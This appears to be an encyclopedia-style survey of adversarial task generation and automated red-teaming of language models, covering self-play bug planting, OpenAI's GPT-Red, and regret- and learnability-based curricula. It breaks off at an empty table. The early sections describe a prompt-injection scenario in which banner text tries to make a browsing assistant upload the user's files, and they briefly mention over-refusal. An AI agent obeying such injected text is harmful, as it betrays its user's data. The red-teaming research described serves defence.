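# Adversarially generated training tasks and automated red-teaming of language models

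## Two kinds of model that look for another model's failures

Adversarial task generation and automated red-teaming both use one AI model to find inputs on which another model fails. In adversarial task generation, a model writes tasks that target the current weaknesses of another model that is being trained, which then practises on those tasks. In automated red-teaming, a model writes inputs to make another model break a rule, for instance by leaking private data or giving dangerous advice, so that developers can count the failures or train the model to avoid them. Recent work on both methods concerns large language models and agents, which are language models with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

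### A planted bug and a doctored web page

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one language model both to plant bugs in software and to fix them. The model starts with an isolated copy of a real code repository and no instructions for running the project's tests. Under one prompt, it explores the code, works out how to run the tests, and plants a bug by deleting a substantial piece of code or undoing an old change. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. Under another prompt, the same model has to fix the bug. Its only description of the bug is the missing test code, which shows how the software should behave. A program then restores the original test files, runs them, and records whether the repair passes.

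OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the other case, a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack its own assistants. Such assistants now work with text that strangers can write. For example, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser views web pages and clicks and types much as its user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare prices on a shopping site, and GPT‑Red controls only a banner on one of the pages. GPT‑Red writes text for the banner, observes how the assistant responds, and revises the text. The attack has worked if the assistant drops the price comparison and uploads the user's files to an outside server.

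A prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in material that a model reads, that tries to override the model's legitimate instructions. Its goal can be anything the user did not want, whereas jailbreaking, the other common kind of attack, aims for a severely unsafe answer. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the mild example of an injection that makes the model reply in a different language. Because the goal can vary, each of GPT-Red's training scenarios comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker controls (a banner, an email body, part of a file, the output of a tool) and what counts as success.

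### The loop and its roles

Both systems repeat the same four steps.

1. A model generates an input, such as a buggy repository or a doctored banner.
2. Another model, or the same model in another role, responds to the input.
3. A program or a further model scores the response.
4. A training algorithm uses the scores to update one or both models, and the loop starts again.

A proposer, also called a teacher, challenger, creator or conjecturer in some papers, generates training tasks. The solver, or student, attempts the tasks and learns from them. In red-teaming, the attacker writes inputs to make another model break a rule, and the defender has to withstand them. A defender that stays fixed is called a target. Wei and colleagues' model is both proposer and solver. GPT-Red is an attacker that trains against a collection of defenders.

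The update in the last step usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) defines the standard terms. An agent acts in an environment. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for every possible action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the network itself. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers only when an action brings more or less reward than expected, making that action more probable in the first case and less probable in the second.

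In the bug-fixing system, the solver receives +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, s, which is the share of the solver's attempts at one task that succeed. The proposer receives −1 for a bug that fails the system's automatic checks and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always fixes or never fixes. For any other valid bug it receives 1 − 1.8s, which is 0.82 if the solver fixes the bug once in ten attempts and −0.62 if it fixes it nine times in ten. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for bugs that the solver fixes only rarely.

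OpenAI describes no such turning point for GPT-Red. The attacker earns reward for a valid failure, and the defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Defenders must complete the task because one that refused to read any web pages would be safe from banners but useless. The milder form of this fault, refusing legitimate requests, is usually called over-refusal.

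Red-teaming's counterpart to the solve rate is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which can be counted per attempt or per scenario. If an attacker makes 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in eight of them and never in the other two, its success rate is 4 per cent per attempt (8 of 200) and 80 per cent per scenario (8 of 10). A percentage therefore means little unless the unit is given. OpenAI uses both counts for GPT-Red in different experiments, and both are legitimate. The scenario count is more relevant to the risk from an adversary who can keep trying, while the attempt count is closer to the odds that any one attack succeeds.

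### What does the scoring

The score can come from a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a program that checks an answer mechanically, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A judge is a learned model that scores an output, for example for harmfulness, and it can be wrong. The bug-fixing loop relies on a verifier. Red-teaming often has to use judges, because no test suite can determine whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attacker whose reward combined the verdict of moderation models, rules specific to the illicit advice it sought, and a bonus for differing from past attacks. For prompt injection, attackers' goals vary so much that no single grader covers them all. However, a short program can check whether some injections succeeded, for example by testing whether a file reached an outside server, so red-teaming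 can sometimes use verifiers too.

### Training against a moving opponent

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because the model fails on them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, one of its production models, this way, using prompt injections that the finished GPT-Red generated. The method can also work without an attacker that learns. A fixed collection of old attacks would be enough for a while, but it would lose its value as the defender improved.

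Self-play removes that limit. In self-play, the opponent or source of tasks is the model itself or another model that learns at the same time. In the simplest version, familiar from chess and Go programs, an agent plays against copies of itself and so always meets an opponent of its own strength. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

Self-play can also be asymmetric, with different jobs for the two sides. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) introduced two agents, Alice, which sets tasks, and Bob, which performs them. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes the procedure. Alice starts in some state of the environment, such as an arrangement of blocks on a table, and acts until it has produced a new arrangement. The environment then resets,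 and Bob has to reach the same arrangement from the same start. Bob earns reward for succeeding, and Alice earns reward for setting goals that Bob cannot achieve. Sometimes Alice is also penalized for goals that the designers consider undesirable. Alice has shown that the goal is possible by reaching it, and when Bob fails, Bob can still learn from the record of Alice's moves. Similarly, the planted bug has at least one repair, because the original code passes the tests.

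Both of the opening cases are asymmetric self-play, but they treat the generating side differently. Wei and colleagues use a single network for both roles and regard planting bugs as valuable training in itself, since the model has to understand a program to break it in a meaningful way. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so that people who would misuse its skill at attacking don't have access to it.

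### Where red-teaming comes from

Task generation developed within reinforcement learning, where Dennis and colleagues introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" in 2020 for automatically generating training environments that adapt to the learner. Red-teaming came from outside computing. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy.

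During the Cold War, red came to stand for the Soviet Union. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes a game that the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, built around an imaginary crisis set in northern Europe in 1966. A RED team played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played every other country. RED and BLUE drew up plans in separate rooms and then revealed them in a joint session, after which CONTROL ruled on what would have happened. Averch and Lavin valued such games as a way to find questions that deserved further study, but did not believe they could predict a crisis.

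Scoring was a weak point even then. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, describes Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The presiding admiral overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. The players also didn't prepare a response to an enemy carrier force appearing on the fleet's flank, as one did in the battle.

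The practice then spread to computer security. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems, and organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists in the 1990s to test their defences. AI developers later borrowed the term from security. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation on a benchmark to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

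People were the first to red-team language models, and by 2022 researchers were also using a second language model to do it. People are slow at red-teaming and cannot produce as many attacks as training needs. The work can also harm them, so *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to question the assumptions behind a plan, but that AI developers have reduced it to hunting for flaws in individual existing models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulations, or that have caused public controversy. Automation probably makes this worse, because a system that learns from scores can only learn to find problems that can be scored.

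### Three uses for a failure

The Defense Science Board gave several reasons for having a red team play the enemy, including exposing vulnerabilities and sharpening skills. It insisted that red against blue "is not a win or lose game", since the exercise was meant to improve the blue team. Developers who generate failures of AI models have similar aims, and it helps to distinguish between measuring a model, repairing it, and making it more capable.

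A developer measures a model by holding it fixed and testing how often and how badly it fails. The result depends as much on the attacker as on the target, since a weak attacker makes any model look safe.

Repair begins after the failures have been measured, when the developer trains the model on them or adds some other safeguard. The repair succeeds only if the model stops failing, on new attacks as well as the ones it trained on, and still does its ordinary work, however many failures were found.

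Wei and colleagues want to make their model more capable. Fixing the planted bugs matters only as training for resolving real software issues, which people report in ordinary language. The researchers therefore test the model on such reports, even though the self-play contains none. For this purpose, a failure is useful only if the solver can learn from it.

A single system can serve more than one of these purposes. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks both to train its models and to evaluate them. Repairing a model's failures also overlaps with improving its capabilities, because telling a user's instruction from a stranger's is a skill.

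Task generation and red-teaming could be one method with two names, or two methods that share a loop. Samvelyan, whose thesis moves from game-playing agents to language models, leans towards the first view. An environment is adversarial to the extent that the agent falls short of the best possible score in it. Every prompt has some safe and appropriate response, if only a refusal, so a harmful answer is a shortfall of the same kind. But the rewards in the two opening cases suggest two methods, since a proposer is penalized if its solver always fails, while an attacker whose defender always fails has a perfect record. If that difference is fundamental, we may learn little about one method from evidence that the other works.

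## Failure, regret and learnability as goals for a task generator

Before researchers trained language models to write tasks, they tested proposers in small simulations, mostly of mazes and simple robots. They rewarded the proposer for finding tasks that the solver failed, tasks on which the solver fell short of the best achievable score, or tasks the solver could learn from at that moment. These goals lead to very different tasks.

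Most of this work uses unsupervised environment design, a framework from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). The developer supplies an environment with some settings left blank. For a maze, the developer fixes how the solver moves and how far it can see, but leaves open the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. Filling in the blanks gives one complete environment, called a level. The proposer chooses levels, the solver trains on them, and the proposer chooses new levels to suit what the solver can now do.

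The simplest proposer ignores the solver and sets the task's free parameters at random, which roboticists call domain randomization. This works badly in mazes, because randomly placed blocks rarely form walls. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes a solver that trained on random levels and then could not find the goal in a plain layout of four rooms, because it had never learned to walk around a wall.

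### Rewarding failure

A proposer could instead build the levels on which the solver scores worst, in the hope of training a solver that can handle any level. This makes the game zero-sum, and it rewards the proposer most for levels that nobody can solve. In a maze, the proposer only has to wall off the goal. The solver then scores zero whatever it does, so no action brings more reward than any other and the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

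Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated hopping robot. Their proposer pushed on the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds of training its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to equal the robot's. Once they were equally strong, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. A permanent limit on the proposer's strength would avoid the collapse, but the developer would have to find the right limit by hand.

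### Regret, and a second agent to measure it

Regret is the best score achievable on a level minus the score that the solver gets:

Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is the level, π is the solver's policy, π*_θ is the best possible policy for that level, and U_θ is the expected score of a policy on that level. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails, and on a level the solver has mastered.

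Suppose a proposer has to choose one of three mazes. A strong second agent, the antagonist, has tried each maze, and its score serves as an estimate of the best achievable score.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Solver's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A proposer that minimises the solver's score picks the sealed maze, from which the solver learns nothing. If it maximises regret instead, it picks the winding maze, because the antagonist has shown that a much better score is possible there.

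In most environments the best policy for each level is unknown, so nobody can compute regret exactly. Dennis and colleagues therefore train the antagonist as well. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), has three learning agents: the adversary (the proposer), the protagonist (the solver), and the antagonist, which is on the adversary's side.

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it starts with an empty grid of 13 by 13 tiles and places the starting point, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, one object at a time.
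2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three agents. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Dennis and colleagues also tried a variant in which the protagonist and antagonist earned the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, and only the adversary was rewarded for regret. This produced more complex behaviour, probably because an agent's regret depends partly on the other agent's luck, which it can neither see nor control.

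The adversary no longer gains by walling off the goal, since the antagonist would fail too. Regret is also higher on easy levels than on hard ones, as long as the solver fails both. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of T steps allowed, scores 1 − 0.9(M/T). With 250 steps allowed, a perfect antagonist scores 0.91 on a maze that takes it 25 steps and 0.55 on one that takes it 125. If the solver scores zero on both, the shorter maze has more regret. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the solver cannot yet solve. Once the solver can solve it, the adversary has to build a slightly harder one, so difficulty increases without anyone having to schedule it.

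Asymmetric self-play had produced a similar effect three years earlier. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Alice's reward is proportional to the time Bob takes minus the time Alice took, or zero if Bob is faster. Long demonstrations reduce Alice's reward, so Alice does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot complete. The paper tests whether adapting the tasks to Bob matters by having Alice wander at random along a corridor of 25 positions. The random Alice helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because Bob never had to make a long trip. The method applies to fewer environments than PAIRED, because Alice can only set tasks by acting them out in an existing world that can be reversed or reset, whereas PAIRED's adversary builds the world itself.

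### The guarantee at equilibrium

The main theoretical attraction of regret is a guarantee about where training could end up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies such that no player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches one, and the adversary and antagonist together are playing their best possible response to the solver, then the solver has a minimax regret policy. This is a policy that achieves

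min over π of ( max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ),

so that its largest regret on any level is as small as any policy can make it.

The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player whose gain is exactly the solver's loss. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and by a classical theorem, a player's equilibrium strategy in such a game minimises its worst-case loss.

A weaker result still holds if the adversary and the antagonist do not coordinate. At equilibrium, the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The solver could always bring regret to zero by copying the antagonist, so regret on the adversary's chosen level cannot be above zero. Since the adversary chose the level with the most regret, regret cannot be above zero on any other level either. However, this does not ensure that the solver performs well if the antagonist performs poorly.

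Decision theory has long studied how to choose without knowing how likely each circumstance is, so the value of a minimax regret policy is a question for that field. Dennis and colleagues match each kind of proposer to a classical rule for such choices. A proposer that generates random levels corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every case as equally likely and selects the policy with the best average result. One that minimises the solver's score corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which selects the policy with the best worst case. One that maximises regret corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

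Two small examples show where the older rules go wrong. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy because its lowest score is one point higher. But the first policy's worst regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so minimax regret picks the second. Now suppose one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while each of five others scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If 75 counts as a success, only the first policy always succeeds. The others average 80, so maximising the average picks one of them. The first policy's worst regret is 25 and each of the others' is 100, so minimax regret picks the first.

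Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two groups of scores is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any minimax regret policy does too.

All of this depends on reaching an equilibrium, and PAIRED does not ensure that training reaches one. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It adds a bonus that keeps the proposer's choices spread over many levels, and proves that, under stated assumptions, its algorithm reaches an approximately stationary policy in a bounded number of steps. At such a point, small changes to the policy barely affect the worst-case objective. But a stationary policy need not be the best one, so the robustness guarantee does not automatically follow.

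### How PAIRED did in practice

Dennis and colleagues tested their solvers on human-designed mazes that the solvers had never seen. They trained five solvers with each method and gave each solver ten attempts per maze. On simple layouts with scattered blocks, random training did about as well as PAIRED. PAIRED did better on two mazes with long, winding routes, where its solvers succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on the first, Labyrinth, and 18 per cent on the second, Maze. Solvers trained against a score-minimising proposer succeeded in 10 per cent and 0 per cent, and solvers trained on random levels never succeeded on either. The ranking supports the theory, but 18 per cent is only nine successes in 50 attempts, and PAIRED's solvers failed too often on both mazes to be considered robust.

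PAIRED also worked outside mazes. Jaques and Dennis describe a later version in which the adversary built practice websites that started with a few elements per page and grew more crowded. Agents trained on them completed 75 per cent of a standard set of web tasks, four times as many as agents trained with the best competing curriculum.

The gap between the antagonist's and the protagonist's performance is a good measure of regret only if the antagonist is close to the best possible. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that the adversary in a car-racing simulator built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The antagonist outperformed the protagonist on these tracks, so the adversary was rewarded. But the protagonist learned habits that failed even on simple tracks, and the tracks became easier over time.

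### Replaying the most useful random levels

Another approach, *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), uses no trained proposer. A generator produces levels at random, and an algorithm keeps a list of them and returns to the ones that seem most useful. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come. *Prioritized Level Replay* scores each level by the average size of the gap between these predictions and what actually happened during the solver's latest attempt.

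The reasoning is that a solver facing a hopeless level expects to fail and does fail, so the error is small. On a level that it has mastered, it expects to succeed and does. Large errors come from levels at the edge of its ability, where the results vary from one attempt to the next. Old scores describe an earlier version of the solver, however, so the method also revisits levels that it has not played for a while. It picks each level to replay with probability

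P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C,

where P_S favours levels with high scores, P_C favours levels that have gone longest without a visit, and ρ sets the balance. This improved results on 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels for each game. Combined with the best earlier method, it raised scores on unseen levels by more than 76 per cent over a standard baseline.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues later brought replay into the theory as a game with two teachers, a generator that makes levels and a curator that selects which ones to repeat. If the curator selects for regret, replay gets a guarantee like PAIRED's, but the original replay method weakens it by also training the solver on every new random level. If q is the share of training that uses these new levels, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores, the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium can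 exceed the best achievable by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)q. When scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses new levels, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

The remedy Jiang, Dennis and colleagues propose is to train on less data. In the robust version of their method, the solver plays each new level only so that the curator can score it, and learns only from replays. In the car-racing simulator, this halved both the training data and the number of updates, yet the solver did significantly better than with ordinary replay across 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. In mazes, both versions of replay needed well under 250 million training steps to overtake PAIRED solvers that had trained for 3 billion. In these worlds, searching through random levels with a good filter beat learning to build levels. They acknowledge that this may not hold elsewhere,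 because the filter can only choose from what the generator produces.

### The trouble with estimating regret

Replay has no antagonist, so it has to estimate regret from the solver's record. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two estimates. Positive value loss averages the solver's prediction errors, counting only those where the result was better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the solver's highest score on the level and subtracts the score it currently predicts. If the solver once scored 0.8 in the winding maze and now predicts 0.2, the estimate is 0.6, which is correct. But if it has never solved the maze, its highest score is 0 and the estimate is roughly 0, as it is for the sealed maze. Without an antagonist, the method cannot distinguish an unsolvable level from one that the solver has not solved yet.

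In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that both estimates sent the solver back to levels it could already do. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers towards a goal using laser range readings. They calculated both estimates for 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained solver never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no connection with whether the solver could still learn from a level, and rose slightly with the solve rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault, because success is hard to predict when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

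This matters because their evidence suggests that regret is a good target. They also tried a score of 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, using only levels they knew to be solvable. The best solve rate on such levels is 1, so 1 − s is close to the true regret, and the solver trained this way was among their best. The same score did badly when they applied it to all levels, including impossible ones. When levels may be unsolvable, 1 − s measures only failure, and the algorithm fills the training with impossible levels.

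### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own solution was to stop estimating regret and measure learnability, which they define as s(1 − s). The expression can be rewritten as

s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)².

The squared term is never negative, so learnability is highest, at 1/4, when s = 1/2. It falls to zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. It is also the variance of a single attempt that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it measures how unpredictable the solver's results are.

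The formula follows from how a simple learner learns. Suppose a task has one step and two possible actions, one that always reaches the goal and one that never does. The solver picks the right action with probability s, and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each update is proportional to the reward, so a failed attempt changes nothing. A success makes the right action more likely by an amount proportional to 1 − s, because the probability has little room to grow when it is already close to 1. Successes happen a fraction s of the time, so the average progress per attempt is proportional to s(1 − s).

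Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a slightly more general result for this kind of task. If luck limits even the best policy to a solve rate of s*, the expected progress is 2ηs(1 − s/s*), where η is the learning rate. This is the familiar s(1 − s) multiplied by a constant when s* is 1, but in general progress peaks when s is half of s*. If the right action reaches the goal only half the time, for instance, the solver is expected to progress most when it succeeds a quarter of the time. Using s(1 − s) here would be misleading, because it peaks at a solve rate of 50 per cent, where the solver has nothing left to learn.

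If the scores of the three mazes are solve rates, s(1 − s) is 0.09 for the open maze, 0.16 for the winding maze and 0 for the sealed maze. Learnability is therefore highest for the winding maze, as regret is. The open maze still scores above 0 because the formula treats the solver's 10% failure rate as room for improvement, even though the antagonist could do no better. The two goals differ sharply on a maze that the antagonist always solves and the solver never does, where regret is 1, the highest possible, and learnability is 0. A solver rewarded only for reaching the goal has little to learn from such a maze until practice elsewhere lets it succeed occasionally, which is the argument for learnability. The argument for regret is that the maze exposes a real weakness that the solver will eventually have to overcome.

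The preference for tasks of middling difficulty is older than the formula. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach many different positions. They counted a goal as suitable if the robot reached it in between 10 and 90 per cent of attempts. One neural network learned to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones, and a second learned to produce goals that the first would classify as suitable. Any lower limit under 25 per cent and any upper limit over 75 per cent gave nearly the same result. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from discarding hopeless and mastered tasks rather than from aiming at a success rate of exactly one half.

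Rutherford and colleagues turned learnability into a training method, Sampling for Learnability. By default it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current solver on each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest s(1 − s). The solver then trains half on levels from this collection and half on new random levels until the method rebuilds the collection.

To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and retested each solver on the small percentage where it did worst. This is a better test of robustness than a few handmade mazes, since robustness is about the worst cases. With a single robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average solve rates, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. It also beat the replay methods in the three other settings they tried. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses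 the learnability score.

Measuring learnability means estimating a solve rate from many attempts, which is practical in a fast simulator but much less so when each attempt is slow. The formula also requires each attempt to have a clear pass or fail result. For tasks with graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the scores over repeated attempts, but they did not test this.

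### Attempts to rescue regret

*TRACED* (2025) adds a second term to positive value loss to improve the estimates. This term measures how badly a model predicts what will happen next in the environment. The paper proves that adding it tightens the worst-case bound on the estimate's error if the new term has the right weight, but a tighter bound doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error on a typical level.

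Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both older estimates overlook the hardest levels. Positive value loss is high when the solver does better than expected, but on a hard level the solver usually does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo works only if the solver has made at least one good attempt. Their test mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the solver can ignore both and walk to the goal, but the few in which the door blocks the only route require a new skill.

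Mead and colleagues' own estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far the solver's final score falls below what its value function predicted along the way. If the value function predicts 0.8 at some point but the solver ends up with 0.2, the difference counts towards regret. With a perfect value function and a predictable environment, some policy could achieve the highest predicted score, so the estimate can never be too high. Real value functions are sometimes too optimistic, so an impossible maze could get a high estimate. Mead and colleagues therefore set the estimate to zero for any level that the solver has never solved, which is also the value learnability gives it. Wei and colleagues similarly penalise their proposer for bugs that the solver never fixes.

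Mead and colleagues also return to training a proposer. PAIRED's adversary places dozens of blocks before it receives any reward, so it is hard to tell which blocks earned it. Their generator instead builds each part of the maze only when the solver is about to see it, and receives reward as the solver goes along. In small mazes, it matched or beat the replay methods. In larger ones it did substantially better, because random generation rarely produced a useful level for replay to find. Random search therefore succeeded in the earlier experiments partly because the mazes were small.

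### When regret cannot fall

A proposer that maximises regret can stop the solver from learning, even if it measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the solver cannot tell which maze it is in. A correct turn scores 1 and a wrong turn −1, so the solver can do no better than guess, for an average of 0. A policy that happened to suit the maze would score 1, so regret is 1 in both mazes, and training cannot reduce it in one without raising it in the other. Suppose the proposer can also build ordinary mazes, where the solver can score at most 0.9. Their regret can never exceed 0.9, so the proposer presents only the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the solver never learns to find its way through an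 ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation, and reproduced it in several experiments. In one, the solver has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The proposer can show or hide the answer, and the reward is ten times as large when the answer is hidden. With robust replay, the solver trained almost entirely on rounds with hidden answers. It learned to guess, which is the best possible strategy in those rounds, but it failed to pull the right lever even when shown the answer. Its policy is still a minimax regret policy, so a solver can fully satisfy the guarantee without learning to use an answer it is shown.

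Learnability, s(1 − s) for a success rate s, can also be high when there is nothing left to learn. A solver that can only guess in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum score of 1/4.

Beukman and colleagues propose playing the regret game in stages. Once the solver has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, their algorithm, ReMiDi, fixes the solver's behaviour in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels. It then starts a new game using only levels that the solver can tell apart from those, and repeats the process. The solver keeps its original guarantee and improves on the other levels. In the lever game, the solver guessed as well as before when the answer was hidden and made no mistakes when the answer was visible. In a test with a similar choice between learnable and unlearnable tasks, a simulated four-legged robot scored 257 for walking after training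 with ReMiDi and −50 after robust replay.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to expose the problem, which they say has not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. In ordinary mazes, a single policy can do well on every level, so regret can always fall. Imperfect regret estimates also happen to help, because a proposer that relies on them is less likely to keep choosing the levels where regret is highest. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires a way to identify which levels look the same to the solver. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their small test environments, but the algorithm would have to learn it in more complicated ones.

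## Language models that write training tasks for a solver

A language model can write programming puzzles, theorems or bugs in real code bases, so it can train a solver in skills that people want, whereas a proposer that arranges walls can only train one to get through mazes. Most systems that use a language model as the proposer reward it according to the solver's solve rate, as the maze experiments did. Their solvers have improved, but several experiments suggest that the solve rate is a less reliable guide to task quality than the maze experiments implied.

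### From mazes to programs

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both writes coding tasks and solves them, and people supply none. The model bases each task on a short Python program it has written. The solver may have to predict the program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of what it does. Running the program shows whether an answer is right.

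Each round starts with a prompt that assigns the model the proposer's role and lists some of its earlier tasks. The model writes a new task and then, in the solver's role, attempts it several times, often eight. As in Wei and colleagues' system, the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, s, and one network learns from both roles. Other systems use two networks that start as copies of the same model and then train separately.

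Language models need tasks of middling difficulty partly because of how they train. The usual algorithms take a group of attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, no attempt stands out and the solver learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of such a wasted group as

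p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, less than 1 per cent of groups go to waste when p is 0.5, but 66 per cent do when p is 0.05, and 92 per cent when it is 0.01.

### Rewards based on the solve rate

Absolute Zero's proposer receives

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

The reward rises as the solver fails more of its eight attempts, but it is zero if all eight fail. A task that the solver almost never gets right will therefore usually get no reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

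Wei and colleagues make the same argument about the reward in their bug-fixing system, Self-play SWE-RL. Their reward, 1 − 1.8s, is 1 − (1 + α)s with α set to 0.8. This equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1 + α, minus α, so the two rewards rank valid tasks in the same order. The value of α affects only how a valid bug with a useless solve rate compares with an invalid one.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims for the middle of the range. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, write its reward as

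r = 1 − 2|s − 1/2| − (a penalty for repetitive questions).

Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when s is one half and falls linearly to 0 as s approaches 0 or 1. R-Zero has no verifier, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and s is the share of attempts that agree with that answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, but four of eight attempts give 12 and the others are scattered. The question earns the highest reward, and the solver then trains towards 12. If all eight attempts give 12, the question counts as mastered.

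Later work has looked for a better signal. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to teach a model to use tools on images, and argues that R-Zero's reward measures the solver's confusion but not whether a question calls for a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions on which several different solvers disagree.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward, the negative of the solver's average score. This is the zero-sum goal that led proposers to wall off mazes. The table compares the four rewards for a task with eight attempts and omits R-Zero's repetition penalty.

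| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
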